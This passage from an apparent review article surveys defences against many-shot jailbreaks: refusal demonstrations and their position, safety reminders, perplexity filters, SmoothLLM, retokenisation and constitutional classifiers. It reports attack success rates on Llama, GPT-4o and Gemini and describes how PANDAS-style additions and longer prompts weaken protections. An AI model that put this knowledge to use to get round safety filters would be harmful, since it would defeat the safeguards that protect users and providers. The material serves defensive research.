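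Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to mark who was speaking by adding vectors to the model's activations, but the vectors either had no effect on the attack or disrupted ordinary in-context learning as well. In another experiment, they trained the model to predict the invented assistant's bad answers too, hoping to sharpen the distinction between fake and real speakers. This made the slopes much flatter, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

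### Warnings and examples of refusal

A provider can also add text that counteracts the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0. One placed 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the user's prompt. The other put a warning about possible tricks before the prompt and a short reminder after it. With 205 harmful shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

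According to the study's main text, these figures come from the deception category, but the appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% here is close to the average success rate of 59% across the four categories in the study's main results at 205 shots. The rate for deception requests alone was 73%.

If the test used 256 questions, the seven-point drop with refusals is smaller than the margin of error for two independent samples. But Anil and colleagues report a slight reduction at every length they tested, so the effect may be real. The effect of the warnings is far too large to be due to chance.

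The paper describes the successful defence only as added text. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported the same drop from 61% to 2% but described a technique that classifies a prompt before modifying it. Such a defence could leave ordinary prompts alone and would probably disrupt normal use less.

The two defences differed in position as well as content. The refusals all came before the 205 harmful examples, whereas part of the warning came immediately before the answer. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests position more directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers put the same refusal example at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the demonstrations, or after the final request. The table shows the success rate of the plain many-shot attack.

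| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal placed at the end reduced the attack success rate far more than ten placed at the start. A defence with ten refusals at the start lowered the rate on HarmBench only to 55%. The single refusal at the end kept the rate on Llama at or below 4.2% as the number of harmful shots rose from 32 to 256.

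This suggests that refusals had little effect on Claude 2.0 more because of their position than their content. Testing the final reminder on Claude 2.0 without the opening warning would have helped confirm this.

The model rarely refused harmless requests when the example refusal was placed at the end, which suggests that the defence doesn't work simply by making the model copy the most recent answer. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless prompts on one benchmark with the example and 9.0% without it, and its score on a mathematics test fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

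The researchers explain the defence by treating harmful demonstrations as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. As they increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved towards those for harmless ones. They argue that the refusal pushes the activations back. But their equation only adds the two shifts, so it doesn't explain why position matters so much. In a model that processes text from left to right, text after the request also can't change the activations at the request, so the refusal must affect the processing that follows, including the answer.

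The lengths of the attacks are also uncertain. The researchers say the main results used 32 shots, but elsewhere they give Llama's 63.5% as its rate at 64 shots. They also say Qwen's rate rose from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, but 39.5% is the rate they give for Qwen in the main results. This uncertainty affects comparisons with other studies more than comparisons between positions.

### Length and the loss of protection

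Ma and colleagues tested a wider range of defences against the plain many-shot attack and PANDAS, which adds approving remarks, a corrected refusal and a tuned mix of topics. The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint and cover 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to three attempts at each. Each cell shows the plain attack's success rate, then PANDAS's.

| Defence | 8 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
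|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 18% | 48% / 74% | 42% / 62% |
| Safety reminder | 0% / 4% | 42% / 72% | 44% / 70% |
| Refusal example, original format | 2% / 6% | 48% / 72% | 46% / 60% |
| Refusal example, same format as the attack | 10% / 32% | 52% / 78% | 48% / 70% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% / 18% | 48% / 74% | 42% / 62% |
| Retokenisation | 6% / 18% | 52% / 74% | 52% / 78% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% / 0% | 38% / 78% | 42% / 70% |

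The safety reminder, an instruction in the system prompt, reduced PANDAS's successes from nine requests to two at 8 shots. At 64 shots it made almost no difference, and at 128 the success rate rose from 62% to 70%. That increase is only four requests, which is weak evidence that the reminder helped the attack. The loss of protection is clearer, and it fits the finding in *Constitutional adapters* that safety instructions weaken as more text separates them from an attack.

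The refusal examples also came at the start. In the original defence's format, they reduced PANDAS's success rate at 8 shots but did little against longer prompts. When they looked like the attack's own demonstrations, they seemed to help the attacker. Ma and colleagues had expected this, because PANDAS itself includes refusals followed by corrections, and the defence's examples resemble those refusals without the corrections. However, the largest increase in the success rate, from 18% to 32% at 8 shots, amounted to only seven requests.

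A similar effect of length and position appears in defences against prompt injection. *MINE* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.1 70B with attacks adapted to each defence. A reminder lowered the attacks' average success rate from 90% to 61% on short texts, but only from 99% to 98% on long texts. A sandwich defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text, lowered the rate to 40% on long texts and 16% on short ones. Text near the end of a long prompt therefore gave some protection even against adapted attacks.

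Changing the model's activations at every token avoids the problem of distance, but in *Constitutional adapters* it also made the main test model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. The paper did not test the method against many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery failed to stop a many-shot attack with added vectors, which is a reason for caution, although they used different vectors, meant to mark who was speaking.

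### Filters and random changes to the text

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the filter changed none of the results, because neither attack relies on strange strings of characters. It should more easily catch an optimised suffix like the one Anil and colleagues added to their demonstrations.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports that a perplexity filter only slightly lowered the plain attack's success rate against Llama on HarmBench, from 63.5% to 56.5%. The two teams may have used different thresholds or demonstrations.

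Retokenisation splits the prompt into unusual tokens, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to it. SmoothLLM stopped PANDAS at 8 shots, but at 64 and 128 shots PANDAS did slightly better against it than against no defence. Ma and colleagues observed that, in longer prompts, the model began to imitate the altered text as well as the harmful answers, so the demonstrations were evidently still clear enough to learn from. Hughes and colleagues' attack, which repeatedly rewords the prompt, shows that random changes can even help an attacker.

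Retokenisation also made the keyword check useless. The check counted every attack as successful at every length, even the plain attack at 8 shots, where the model judge found harmful answers to only 6% of requests. The model had probably copied the altered spelling or spacing into its refusals, so the check missed them.

At 64 shots, PANDAS beat the plain attack by 22 to 40 points with each defence in place, and by 26 points with none, so its additions did not depend on anything these defences removed. The same comparison for each component would show whether approving remarks, the most reliable component, also account for the lead under these defences.

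### Input and output classifiers

A classifier can block a prompt or an answer without changing how likely the model is to comply. It therefore shows little about why the attack works, but it can stop an attack that would have succeeded against the model alone.

Plain many-shot prompts are easy for an input classifier to detect because they contain so much openly harmful text. In *Rapid Response* (2024), they had a success rate of zero when a classifier screened the input. Their length does not necessarily make them harder to detect. In *LongGuard*, the main problem for detection was harmless text diluting the unsafe part, and plain many-shot prompts contain little harmless text. The zero rate does not cover refined attacks, and a provider would still have to check how often the classifier blocks legitimate long documents.

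Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* describes a system for the company's own models that screens inputs and outputs with separate classifiers trained on synthetic data. The company later replaced these with one classifier that judges each output together with its input. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of a prompt that uses "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents. The answer looks harmless unless the classifier also sees the prompt.

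*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that human testers found 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt with the combined classifier than with separate ones, though the combined classifier needed more computing power. The figure covers human attempts in general, so it doesn't measure the defence against many-shot prompts specifically. The combined classifier probably helps less against a plain many-shot prompt, which looks harmful even without its answer, than against one disguised by an encoding or other means.

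### Evidence from deployed models

Meta trained Llama 3.1 to resist long-context attacks. The plain many-shot attack still often succeeded on the 8-billion-parameter model in Ma and colleagues' final tests, but it rarely succeeded in Kim and colleagues' tests, which used different demonstrations. Meta's training may therefore work against only some many-shot prompts, but a fair test would need a version of the model without that training.

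Commercial models have been more resistant in the few tests available. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge. The table shows success rates without the refusal defence. It also includes two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo (which escalates gradually) and X-Teaming (which adapts to the model's replies).

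| Model and benchmark | Plain many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 10.2% | 10.5% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 10.1% | 10.6% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | 10.5% | 10.8% | 57.0% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AdvBench | 10.2% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 95.7% |

PANDAS raised the success rate on commercial models by no more than half a percentage point, but in the same study it raised the rate on AdvBench from 74.8% to 96.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Improvements on small open models may therefore not carry over to commercial ones. The comparison could understate PANDAS if the researchers did not tune its mix of topics for each commercial model.

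The main results don't include plain requests without demonstrations, so part of the 10% may not be due to the many-shot attack. The rates are also oddly similar across two models and two benchmarks. Still, the multi-turn attacks succeeded, which shows that both models could be jailbroken and that many-shot prompts were comparatively ineffective.

On other commercial-scale models, the plain attack's success rate generally rose as shots were added, reaching 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots. A single refusal after the request kept the rate at or below 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3.

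All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. None of the studies discussed here gives a controlled success rate for a text-only many-shot attack on a flagship commercial model released in 2026. The security company Adversa AI claims in *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026) that its few-shot attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 in its best configuration but never on GPT-5.

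A single success rate can also hide large differences between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. He attributes the gap to companies investing in protection against particular kinds of misuse. Tests of many-shot attacks on current systems would therefore need to report results by subject.
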